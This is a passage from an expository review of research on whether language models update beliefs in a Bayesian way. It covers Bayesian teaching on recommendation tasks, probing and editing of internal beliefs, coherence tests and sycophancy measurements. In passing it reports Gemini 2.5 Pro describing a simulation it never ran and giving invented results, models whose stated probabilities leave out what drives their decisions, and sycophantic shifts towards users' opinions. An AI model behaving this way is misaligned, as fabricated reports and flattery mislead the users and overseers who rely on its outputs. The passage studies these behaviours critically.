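An exact program already handles flights, so Bayesian teaching has little practical value unless it also works on other tasks. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested the flight-trained models on two other tasks without further training. The hotel task has the same form, with distance to the centre, price, rating and amenities as the features. The shopping task uses real products with written descriptions, and a user might want a shirt that is machine washable or a bed with a wooden frame. Nobody has written an exact Bayesian assistant for the shopping task, because there are too many possible preferences and they are too hard to list.

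| Model and task | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B, hotels | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hotels | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, shopping | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, shopping | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The shopping results are more important because that domain has no hand-written hypothesis set. Bayesian teaching improved on the untrained models by 11 to 26 points, though for Qwen the difference between the two teachers was too small to be statistically reliable. Models trained directly on shopping conversations reached between 81% and 84%, so direct training is still the better option when such data can be collected.

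It is less clear what skill transferred. All three tasks consist of five rounds in which the user picks one of a few options and the assistant sees the right answer. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program on tasks that differ more from each other: recommending films, working out hidden logic circuits and guessing words. The model also had to choose its own questions. When they trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, it did no better than the untrained model, and in one case worse. The flight-trained models may have learned a procedure for one kind of conversation, which they can apply to new products, without learning to update beliefs in general.

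### Stated preferences and direct recommendations

A language model may infer the user's preferences more accurately than its recommendations suggest. To test this, Qiu and colleagues had the simulated user ask, "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?", and repeat the question for each of the other features. For open models, they read the token probabilities of the five possible answers and put them into the exact assistant's decision rule to choose a flight. The table compares the accuracy of these choices with that of the model's direct recommendations after five rounds.

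| Model | Untrained: direct / from beliefs | Oracle-trained: direct / from beliefs | Bayes-trained: direct / from beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% / 48% | 61% / 64% | 76% / 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% / 47% | 62% / 66% | 75% / 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% / 34% | 53% / 36% | 68% / 36% |

Doing the arithmetic outside the model improved the scores of the untrained Gemma and Llama by about 10 points. It also helped the two closed models, which had to write out their probabilities as numbers. GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 42% to 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 51% to 57%. Gelpí and colleagues similarly found that models did better when they supplied the parts of a Bayesian calculation separately.

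After Bayesian teaching, the advantage disappeared, and Gemma and Llama did slightly better when they recommended a flight directly. One reason may be that the indirect method uses a separate question for each feature and treats the answers as independent, although what a choice implies about one feature often depends on the user's preference for another. In the small example, a user who picks A and doesn't mind the price must like long flights, and separate answers would not capture that connection.

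Training raised Qwen's direct accuracy from 37% to 68%, but the preferences it stated were nearly as uninformative as before. Anyone who checked only those stated preferences would have concluded that the training had failed. A model's answers about its beliefs may therefore not reflect what drives its recommendations.

A model can also learn both abilities together. When the researchers trained Gemma on the exact assistant's estimates of the user's preferences as well as its recommendations, Gemma scored 78% when it recommended directly and 79% when its recommendations were derived from its stated beliefs, close to the exact assistant's 81%.

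### Real people and a likelihood that allows no mistakes

The simulated users always choose the flight they prefer. To test noisier evidence, Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to rate their own preferences for the four features and then choose flights in line with those ratings over five rounds. Only 60% of the choices matched the flight that the ratings implied, compared with the third expected from random choices.

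Some of the mismatches were probably slips. Others may have occurred because four ratings on a five-point scale cannot express that someone will pay more for a direct flight but only up to $500. Some participants may also have misdescribed their preferences, as happened in GATE's email test. The study cannot distinguish between these causes.

The exact assistant and the trained models did much worse with these people than with simulated users. Surprisingly, the untrained models did better with real people. They were accurate from the start but did not improve over the rounds. Most participants wanted the same things, such as low prices, so guesses based on common tastes were often right. When the researchers tested the untrained Gemma on simulated users with the participants' stated preferences, its accuracy was around 60%, compared with 37% for the full range of users. A good prior can therefore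 make up for not learning about each user, at least when users have ordinary tastes.

The Bayes-trained models improved over the rounds and did better than the exact assistant they were trained to imitate. The exact assistant's likelihood explains much of this difference, because a single inconsistent choice permanently rules out the person's true preferences. If each choice has an independent 60% chance of matching a person's stated preferences, those preferences remain possible after all five rounds for only about 8% of people.

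In the small example, suppose the person is the first user in the table, who dislikes both high prices and long flights, but clicks on D in the second round by mistake. The exact assistant rules this user out and keeps the three who prefer D. If the person then makes the right choice from a similar set of flights, the assistant rules out those three as well. Every user now has probability zero, so Bayes' rule gives no answer.

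A likelihood that allows for mistakes avoids this. If the assistant assumes that people choose the best flight 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time, the person's true preferences still have a probability of 9% after the slip. After two more rounds with similar flights and correct choices, that probability rises to 41%, the highest of any set of preferences.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, found that the exact assistant's fifth-round accuracy in the full task fell from 81% to 68% when one of the user's choices was random, and to 42% when three were. Qiu and colleagues found that the Bayes-trained Gemma was more accurate than the exact assistant when 10% to 60% of a simulated user's choices were wrong.

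The exact assistant did worse than the language models trained to imitate it because it had a bad model of people, so the result is not evidence against Bayes' rule. Ghosal and colleagues' advice to guess a low β when in doubt applies here, since this assistant uses the highest possible β. A fairer comparison would use an exact assistant with an error rate fitted to real choices and a prior that reflects common tastes.

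A program that allows for mistakes can ask redundant questions when its users make none. Li, Chang and Garcia gave their film-recommending program a softer likelihood, corresponding to a β of 10, although their simulated users answered without error. On 6% of its turns, the program repeated a question the user had already answered, because it calculated that a second answer would still provide information.

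The trained models' tolerance of mistakes is harder to explain, because their training conversations contained none. They probably acquired it by copying the exact assistant imperfectly. An imperfect copy does not rule anything out completely, so later choices can still change its recommendation. If this is right, the tolerance is an accident, and better imitation could remove it. A perfect copy would do as badly with real people as the exact assistant does.

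This is the main drawback of learning a likelihood implicitly. A designer who thinks a Boltzmann-rational model treats people's choices as too reliable can lower β, but a trained language model has no such setting. The designer can instead change the teacher's likelihood and retrain, or train on real people's choices. The second option, a form of oracle teaching, needs more data for the reasons above. But in principle the model would then learn how people actually choose, including their mistakes, whereas Bayesian teaching passes on the designer's assumptions.

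### What happens inside the trained models

A model could recommend the right flights without representing the user's preferences. Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the models that Qiu and colleagues trained, mainly Gemma 2 9B, and set four requirements for calling a model a Bayesian decision maker. The model must act like the exact Bayesian assistant, represent the same beliefs internally, use them to make its recommendations, and turn them into a choice as the theory prescribes.

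For the first requirement, they measured Bayes accuracy, which is how often a model recommends the same flight as the exact assistant. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.84, the oracle-trained model 0.69, and the untrained model close to the 0.33 expected from guessing. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model. This is a useful check because the order of the evidence shouldn't matter here, but *Everything Is Prediction* notes that language models are often sensitive to the order of examples.

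The Bayes-trained model's mistakes were also more reasonable. When it disagreed with the exact assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the last. The oracle-trained model gave them 48% and 26%. Both models were too decisive, giving their chosen flight an average probability of more than 70%, compared with 46% under the assistant's probabilities, which come from a Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

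The second requirement concerns what the model represents. The researchers used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from the numbers inside a model as it processes text, to look for the exact assistant's beliefs about each of the user's preferences before the final round. They could read nothing from the early layers, but the beliefs began to appear from about the 15th of the model's 42 layers. At best, the probes' Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact beliefs was 0.25 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 for the oracle-trained one. A probe that gave every answer equal probability would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

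Even if a belief can be read from the model's internal state, the model may not use it to make recommendations. To test this third requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the beliefs. They averaged the model's internal state over 500 conversations in which the exact assistant was most confident of, say, a preference for long flights, and blended this average into the model's internal state in other conversations. If the model uses its beliefs, its recommendation should change when the exact assistant's would and otherwise stay the same. Averaged over these two cases, the Bayes-trained model responded correctly 77% of the time and the oracle-trained model 52%. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 50%. Blending in random numbers of the same size had almost no effect.

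The gap between the models may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose the size and position of the edit to suit the Bayes-trained model. The effect was weaker in Llama and close to chance in Qwen, the model whose stated preferences had also been uninformative.

The edit had to be spread across tokens and layers to work well. The researchers used 32 tokens and eight layers, and somewhat smaller edits also worked. But editing only four tokens changed few recommendations, and editing a single point had no effect, so the model does not seem to store its belief in one place. The researchers also tested how the belief forms. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether it updates after each round and carries the result forward or goes over all the evidence at the end. They blocked some of the connections between parts of the conversation so that the model could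 use only one of these methods. Bayes accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when the model could only use all the evidence at the end, and to 0.56 when it could only carry a result forward. Neither method fully describes the model, but it seems to rely more on rereading the conversation than on keeping a running posterior.

For the last requirement, the researchers applied the exact assistant's decision rule to the beliefs they had extracted with probes. With the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, the rule scored 0.86, only 0.02 more than the model alone. With the oracle-trained model's beliefs, it scored 0.78, a gain of 0.09. The oracle-trained model therefore contained useful information that it did not use, which fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that its stated beliefs led to slightly better recommendations than its direct answers. The Bayes-trained model made nearly full use of its beliefs, and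 its remaining errors came mostly from errors in those beliefs.

This conclusion depends on linear probes, which find only information stored in a simple form, so the models may contain more accurate beliefs than the researchers could read. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayes-trained model meets the first two requirements and partly meets the other two. They judge the models throughout against the exact assistant, which uses a 0-or-1 likelihood, so a model that handled people's mistakes more sensibly would score lower on Bayes accuracy.

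### Training a model to write its beliefs down

A designer cannot easily inspect or correct a model's beliefs if they are spread over many layers and tokens. Li, Chang and Garcia trained their model to write down the Bayesian program's beliefs before acting. In the film task, the model asked ten questions comparing pairs of films, then wrote out an estimate of the user's eight weights and a score for each of 40 candidate films before recommending one. It recommended the user's favourite 34.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a model trained only on the program's questions and recommendations, and 41% for the program itself.

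The model without written beliefs asked fairly good questions. When the researchers applied an exact calculation to its conversations, they achieved much of the program's success, so the model's main weakness was drawing conclusions from the answers. The model that wrote out its beliefs came close to the correct ones given the questions it asked, and it almost always recommended the film it had scored highest.

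A teacher with a more exact posterior did not always produce a better student. In the film task, switching to a more exact teacher raised the student's success from 34.5% to 40.9%. In the circuit task, where students learned from actions alone, it lowered success from 92% to 64%, though both teachers solved every circuit. The researchers suspect that the more exact teacher was harder to copy because it chose less predictably among equally good questions. They trained each student only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

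Written beliefs can also bring back the problem of ruling out the correct answer. In the word-guessing task, the model kept a written list of the words still possible, and in about 2% of games it crossed out the correct one. Its teacher never made this error, so the training conversations contained no example of recovering from it, and the model repeated the same wrong guess until the game ended.

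## Testing language models' posteriors against exact ones

Checking whether a written belief is right requires knowing the correct posterior. Filbry and colleagues built problems in which a conventional program can calculate it, and asked how much of the calculation a language model can do alone. They tested whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, how far its posterior lies from the exact one, and how much its errors worsen its choices about what to investigate next.

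### Betting against a model

The coherence test checks forecasts of real events for Dutch books. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% probability that it would not. If Gemini bought a ticket on each outcome at those prices, it would pay 1.23 and get back exactly 1, the same kind of sure loss as with the cocoa and noodle tickets. Gemma 4 31B gave 15% and 80% for the same two questions, which add up to less than 100%. A bettor could buy both tickets from Gemma for 0.95 and collect 1.

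Another kind of bet uses two events, one of which implies the other. Gemini estimated a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. The bettor buys a ticket from Gemini for 0.60 that pays 1 if the first event happens, and sells Gemini a similar ticket on the second for 0.80. If Russia controls at least 75%, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel. If it controls less than 70%, neither pays. Gemini loses 0.20 in both cases, and 1.20 if Russia's share is in between, because only the ticket Gemini sold pays.

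Filbry and colleagues also compared two wordings of the same event. Gemini gave a 3% probability to "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% to a death toll that would "reach four figures". This inconsistency matters most for goal inference, where the hypotheses are sentences. If "wants a sweet drink" and "wants a sugary drink" get different probabilities, the posterior depends partly on which phrase the system happened to write.

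Some of these failures may be noise, because the researchers left some randomness in the models' answers and counted any deviation as a failure. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths had already found that a model's repeated judgements of the same event vary, and that they vary most for probabilities in the middle of the scale. A model that answers 50% once and 55% the next time would fail the wording test even if wording had no effect on it. Noise is a less convincing explanation for a gap of 23 points. One pair was also not quite equivalent, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen 2.5 could therefore reasonably give 70% to the rule being blocked and 60% to it being struck down.

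Within a single conversation, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma's was even lower. Part of this improvement is easy to achieve, because a model with its earlier answer of 35% in context only has to subtract it from 100%. This makes the two answers coherent but doesn't make the 35% more accurate.

### Distance from the exact posterior

For the second test, the researchers invented a game called ProteinWorld, in which a model runs experiments to identify one of eight fictional proteins. The names and numbers are new in every game, so the model can't recall the answer from training. The prompt states the prior, the full likelihood and the results so far.

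A smaller example with four proteins shows the calculation. An experiment measures a property called the Helix-Torsion Index and gives a reading of −1.47. This is about one standard deviation from the average for the protein Xylocorein (−0.78) and 2.7 standard deviations from the average for Nebulase (0.94). The bell-curve formula gives likelihoods of 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. With equal priors, the posterior for Xylocorein is 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 97%.

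Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 64% and Nebulase 36%, a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.32 from the exact answer. With written reasoning, it gave 97% and 3%.

The other game was Twenty Questions, where nobody can write down the true likelihood. Filbry and colleagues instead asked the model how probable each answer was for each animal, multiplied these probabilities, and compared the product with the model's judgement of how well the animal fitted the whole conversation. This measures only whether the model's judgements are consistent with each other. A model that wrongly rated penguins as likely to fly would still get a perfect score if its judgements of whole conversations reflected the same mistake.

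The third test measured the harm to later decisions. An exact Bayesian program played the same games and chose its own experiments or questions, and the researchers compared the probabilities that the program and the model gave to the true answer. They averaged over 40 games because an overconfident model can beat the exact program in a single game by luck.

None of the five models run without reasoning updated accurately in either game. The stronger ones usually ranked the right protein first but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing. In both games, the exact program's lead over each model on the true answer rose above 30 percentage points.

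Three of the models could also reason before answering, and reasoning changed the results greatly. In ProteinWorld, their divergence stayed close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the exact program did. In Twenty Questions, Gemma remained mostly consistent with its own answer probabilities for up to ten questions. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld were arithmetic errors or cases where the model ran out of space before it finished. The models also kept re-checking correct answers for thousands of tokens, so an assistant that updates its beliefs after every remark would need that extra computation each time.

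### Simulations that never ran

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the properties depend on one another in such a way that the likelihood has no closed formula. The usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random samples for each protein and averages how well they predict the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation without a hint. It could not run one, but it described running one and reported the supposed output.

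The table shows one such problem with four proteins. The last row gives the divergence from the exact posterior, calculated from the rounded probabilities.

| Protein | Exact | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
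| Divergence | – | 1.1 | 4.9 | almost 0 |

Telling Gemini not to simulate stopped it from making things up but worsened its score. It reasoned from each protein's average values, ignored the spread around them, and assigned zero probability to two proteins whose exact posterior probabilities total 42%. The size of the 4.9 divergence is somewhat arbitrary, because Filbry and colleagues replace each zero with one in a million to keep the divergence finite.

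Once Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein. Across all the hard games, it then matched the exact program in both its posteriors and its success at finding the right protein. Gemma 4 31B identified that it had no way to run code and went straight to an approximation instead of inventing the output.

### Does a reasoning model still need BED-LLM?

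Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM, which does most of its calculation outside the language model, and compared it with a single prompt. They tested both on the 40 animals, using the three open models that can reason. They prompted the model to list up to ten animals that were still possible, think of up to ten questions, estimate the expected information gain of each question and ask the best one. The prompt did at least as well as BED-LLM throughout the game, and better at some points.

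This is the evidence for their suggestion that reasoning models may not need such programs. The evidence is limited because the prompt spells out much of the same procedure. It shows that these models can follow the procedure in their own reasoning, at least for animals, about which they have a great deal of information. With 40 games, each success rate also has a standard error of up to 8 points, so a modest advantage for either method could have gone unnoticed.

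The comparison also measured only whether the model found the animal. A shopping assistant that must decide between buying and asking another question needs a sound probability as well as a good best guess. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of the model's beliefs, so that those beliefs stay coherent across conversations and people can inspect them.

### From a person's type to a person's rating

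*BayesBench* includes a test much closer to goal inference. The test used real film ratings to define four types of user, then showed a model 50 ratings by a new user, one at a time. The model had to identify the user's type and predict how they would rate one further film. Labels replaced the films' titles and genres, so the model could use only the pattern of ratings.

An exact program first uses the observed rating to update the probability of each type, then averages the types' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two types, that type A gives a certain film five stars 40% of the time and type B 10% of the time. A five-star rating then favours A by four to one, so if the types were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A rises to 80%. If A gives a second film five stars 50% of the time and B 5% of the time, the predicted probability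 of five stars for that film is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 41%.

The researchers tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and read their probabilities from the output layer, without written reasoning. They measured error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In the table, 0 means the distributions are identical and 100 means they don't overlap.

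| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

Larger models were better at inferring the type, but their rating distributions were generally further from the exact ones. Overconfidence probably explains much of this. Suppose the exact distribution over one to five stars is 5%, 10%, 25%, 35% and 25%. An uninformed guess of 20% for every rating is at a distance of 25 from it. If a model correctly identifies four stars as the most likely rating, but gives it 95% and splits the rest evenly, the distance is 60.

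Some distance between the models' posteriors and the exact ones was unavoidable, because the models saw only each type's average rating for a film while the exact program used the full distributions. When asking for ratings, the researchers also tried telling the model which type it had judged the user most likely to be. This modestly improved some predictions. Working out what someone is like and using that to predict their choices are evidently separate skills in these models, as Qiu and colleagues found with flights.

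A simpler test with a biased coin shows the same overconfidence. If every bias is equally likely at first, the exact probability that the next flip is heads, after h heads in n flips, is (h + 1) / (n + 2), so seven heads in eight flips give 80%. Small models tended to stay too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too close to 0% or 100%.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues reported more favorable results in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. In their coin experiments, models broadly followed Bayes' rule and deviated mainly because of poor priors. But a prior's influence should fade as flips accumulate, so a poor prior alone is unlikely to explain overshooting late in a sequence of 100. The BayesBench researchers think the models can follow Bayes' rule but that this ability depends heavily on circumstances. For the smaller models, even showing the flips one by one instead of all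 together changed the answers.

### When the exact update does worse

Outside such games, a model's own prior and likelihood are often the only ones available. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compare a model's posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from that prior and likelihood, and call the deviation the information processing gap. They tried several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, but with others the model seemed to follow a rule of thumb it had learned. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than the nearly Bayesian updates.

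This can happen when the model's likelihood is wrong. Suppose an assistant starts with cocoa at 40% and uses a likelihood ratio of ten to one in favour of cocoa for "something sweet", when the true ratio is two to one. Bayes' rule gives 87% with the assistant's ratio and 57% with the true one. An assistant that moves only to 60%, because it tends to update too little, has a large information processing gap but is nearly right. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is misspecified.

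This is a warning for systems such as LAIP, which take likelihoods from a language model and multiply them exactly. Exact multiplication removes one source of error, but it also removes any cautious updating that was compensating for bad likelihoods. Softening the likelihoods, as CA-BED does, restores some of that caution and lets the designer adjust it.

A more lenient measure of agreement with Bayes' rule is the correlation between the changes in a model's beliefs and the changes Bayes' rule implies given the model's own likelihoods. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) used this measure and found that larger and more capable models scored higher. As in the comparisons with human judges, a high correlation does not mean that the changes were the right size. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used this kind of measure in games with hidden information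 and found that updating got worse as the games went on. In the early rounds, the model's internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than its stated beliefs did.

### Beliefs that drift without evidence

We can test a model for Bayesian behaviour without knowing its prior or likelihood, because a Bayesian's current probability must equal the average probability they expect to hold after hearing the evidence. For the shopper who wants cocoa with probability 40%, the likelihoods from the first shopping example give a chance of 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.02, or 9.2%, of hearing "I'd like something sweet". If the assistant hears it, the probability of cocoa rises to 87%. If it hears anything else, the probability falls to about 35%. Weighted by how likely each case is, these average exactly 40%. A Bayesian who expected a different average should already have changed their current probability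 to match it.

When a Bayesian model continues a series of data with its own predictions, it gains no outside information, so its later predictions should not drift on average. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes tested language models for it on artificial tasks such as coin flips. They found that the predictions did drift and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

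In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. A model answered the same question repeatedly in one sequence, with its earlier answers in context. When Llama 3.1 8B answered a question about everyday knowledge this way, its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the early answers give the model information about its own uncertainty. For example, the answers B, B, D, B indicate that it gave D some probability. Starting the sequence with five answers from separate conversations removed most of the drift, and so did training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

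Settling down is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian behaviour, since a model that outputs 40% whatever the shopper says never drifts. Coherence does not guarantee calibration either. On the everyday-knowledge questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.13 with no starting answers, 0.15 with one and 0.20 with five, although accuracy rose from 50% to 78%. On a general-knowledge test, the gap shrank instead.

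The same reasoning works when real evidence arrives. If goals that start with a high probability tend to become more probable, the assistant is giving too much weight to its prior. If they tend to become less probable, it is giving too much weight to the new evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) measured this in reasoning models choosing experiments. The models seemed to replace most of their prior beliefs at the first step, after which their updates were better calibrated.

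That is a problem for a designer who hopes to supply a good prior in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues also found that the flips a model had seen outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found that Llama 3.1 70B, when playing poker, gave far too little weight to how common different hands are and too little to its opponent's actions. Its beliefs were slightly closer to a calculation from the cards alone than to one that included the betting. An assistant that infers goals from behaviour needs to use both prior probabilities and observed actions well.

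### Reasoning cannot supply a missing likelihood

The ProteinWorld results seem to conflict with *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which found that more reasoning brought no consistent benefit. The researchers asked eleven models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give a 95% interval for each. The intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but they did so between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

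Across the models that could reason, more reasoning effort widened the intervals relative to the estimates, but the intervals did not contain the true value significantly more often. The effect on accuracy varied by model. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium effort, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%. These comparisons are rough because some models declined more questions at one effort level than at another.

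ProteinWorld states the prior and the likelihood, so the model only has to calculate, which it can do in written reasoning. Hobor and colleagues' questions involve no updating, but the model has to come up with the numbers itself and judge how far to trust them. On percentages from a US health survey, the models' median answer was 18% and the true median was 40%. More careful arithmetic would not correct that error. Reasoning can still help a model recall or combine facts, which may be why GPT-5.2 improved, but it does not reliably reveal which facts are missing.

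In goal inference, a model usually has to guess the kind of numbers that ProteinWorld gives in the prompt. For example, nobody tells a shopping assistant what share of customers want cocoa, or how often those customers say "something sweet". The gem game is one exception, because a planner could work out how a sensible player would move. When a reasoning model has to guess, it may combine its guesses perfectly and still be confidently wrong. The Twenty Questions results do not rule this out, because they show only that reasoning brings a model closer to its own guesses.

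Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. On 30% of the questions, they measured how far the truth lay from each estimate relative to the width of the stated interval, then used those measurements to widen the intervals for the remaining questions. In most cases this brought coverage close to 95%. A similar correction for goals would need a record of cases in which the person's true goal later became known, and new users would have to resemble the people in that record. The correction would make the assistant less overconfident, but it wouldn't provide any more information about what a particular person wants.

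### Choices that reveal more than the stated probability

Even a well-calibrated stated probability is of little use to an inspector if something else drives the model's actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their stated probabilities in medical cases. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, with the same information, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

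If a model's stated probability includes all the information it has about whether a patient is ill, then its decision should add no further information about the patient. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30% for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses the condition in forty of them. If half of those forty are ill, but only a sixth of the other sixty are, then the diagnoses reflect information about who is ill that the stated probability leaves out. This test requires no assumption about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, which is unknown.

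All 16 combinations of four models and four medical problems failed the test. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Some of this reduction could come from rounding, because a model that writes 30% whenever its evidence points to anything between 27% and 33% leaves out information that may still affect its decision.

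Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. This clearly held in nine combinations and clearly failed in one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever. For the strongest models, then, the stated probability is an imperfect but useful summary of what guides the decision. Passing both tests would still not prove that a model reports its beliefs accurately, since a sufficiently capable model could misreport them and pass.

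A model can pass this kind of test and fail the coherence tests, or the reverse. To test coherence, the researchers asked models for the probability that a patient was ill with one fact about the patient withheld, then for the probability given each possible value of that fact. The weighted average of the later answers should equal the first answer, but it was often far from it. The models that were best at acting on their stated beliefs were not always the most coherent.

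### Taking the user's word for it

An assistant usually has to infer the goals of the person it is talking to, and language models tend to agree with that person. This sycophancy is hard to measure because an opinion can be evidence, so a rational listener should often move towards it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) separates sycophancy from rational updating by changing who holds the opinion. A model judges, for instance, whether an action was moral, first with no opinion in the prompt, then with an unnamed third person's opinion, and then with the same opinion presented as the user's. The paper measures sycophancy as the extra movement towards the opinion when it is the user's.

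They also ask the model for its prior and likelihoods and compute the posterior these imply. Suppose that posterior is 57%. If the model answers 57% when no one gives an opinion, 62% when a third person does and 74% when the user does, the 12-point gap between the last two answers is due only to who gave the opinion. Another model with the same implied posterior might underreact to evidence and answer 48% when no one gives an opinion. If the user's opinion raises that answer to 57%, it matches the posterior only because of sycophancy.

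Atwell and colleagues found sycophantic shifts across several models and three kinds of task. As in the example, the effect on accuracy depended on whether a model already updated too much or too little. The shifts significantly increased the error for most models that updated too much. Training models to give the posterior implied by their own priors and likelihoods reduced both the sycophancy and the error, though Chen and colleagues' results show that this posterior can be wrong.

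Taking part in a conversation can have a similar effect even when the user states no opinion. In another BayesBench test, models judged who was at fault in personal disputes posted on Reddit. When a model advised a simulated version of the poster, it gave a lower probability that the poster was to blame than when it only read the facts. The difference was largest when the model had seen little of the evidence. The larger models mostly corrected it later, while the smaller ones tended to keep favoring the poster.

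BASIL's comparison needs adjusting before anyone applies it to goals. A shopper knows what they want better than a third person does, so "I want cocoa" should change an assistant's beliefs more than "she wants cocoa", and the extra change isn't sycophancy. Users don't have the same authority over facts that aren't about themselves. An assistant should believe a shopper who says "I'm allergic to nuts", but it should check the label if the same shopper says "I'm sure this cake has no nuts in it".

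## How well a role-played person stands in for a real one

A shopper with a nut allergy may also say nothing about it, and the assistant then has to decide what the silence means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of customers have a nut allergy. Language models playing allergic customers mention it in their first message 90% of the time, but real allergic customers do so only 40% of the time. Customers without an allergy never mention one. An assistant that takes its likelihood from the simulated customers reads a first message with no allergy in it and computes

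P(allergy | silence) = 0.05 × 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.5%

For real customers the 0.10 should be 0.60, which gives 3.1%, so the assistant underestimates the risk by a factor of six. If it asks about allergies only when the probability is above 1%, it will not ask any silent customer, and it will unknowingly choose food for 30 allergic people in every 1,000 customers. It will also undervalue the question, because it calculates that a truthful answer gives 0.05 bits of information when the correct figure is 0.20.

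If the customer sends a second message without mentioning an allergy, and the assistant counts it as independent evidence, the probability of an allergy drops further, to 0.05%. But real customers who didn't think of their allergy the first time may be no more likely to think of it the second time, in which case the probability should still be about 3%.

A simulated user can also volunteer too little. The one in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) follows a rule to reveal a fact only when a question matches it. Because it volunteers nothing, its silence provides no information, and the probability stays at 5%. That is too high, but the only harm is some unnecessary questions.

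### Passing a test on the same simulated customers

Researchers use simulated users to estimate the likelihood in goal inference and to test the finished system. For example, the first version of GOOD estimates the likelihood by having a language model speak as a person with each goal.

Suppose the shop's designers test their assistant on the same simulated customers that supplied its likelihood. Of 1,000 customers, 50 are allergic, and 5 of those stay silent. Allergic customers therefore make up 0.5% of the 955 who stay silent, as the assistant predicted. The assistant looks perfectly calibrated and misses 5 allergies, but it would miss 30 among 1,000 real customers. A larger test would only estimate the same wrong rate more precisely, because the likelihood and the simulated customers share the same mistake.

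In BED-LLM, Choudhury and colleagues guarded against this by using one model to generate the questions and a different one to generate the answers. This precaution works only to the extent that the second model's responses differ from those the first would produce.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

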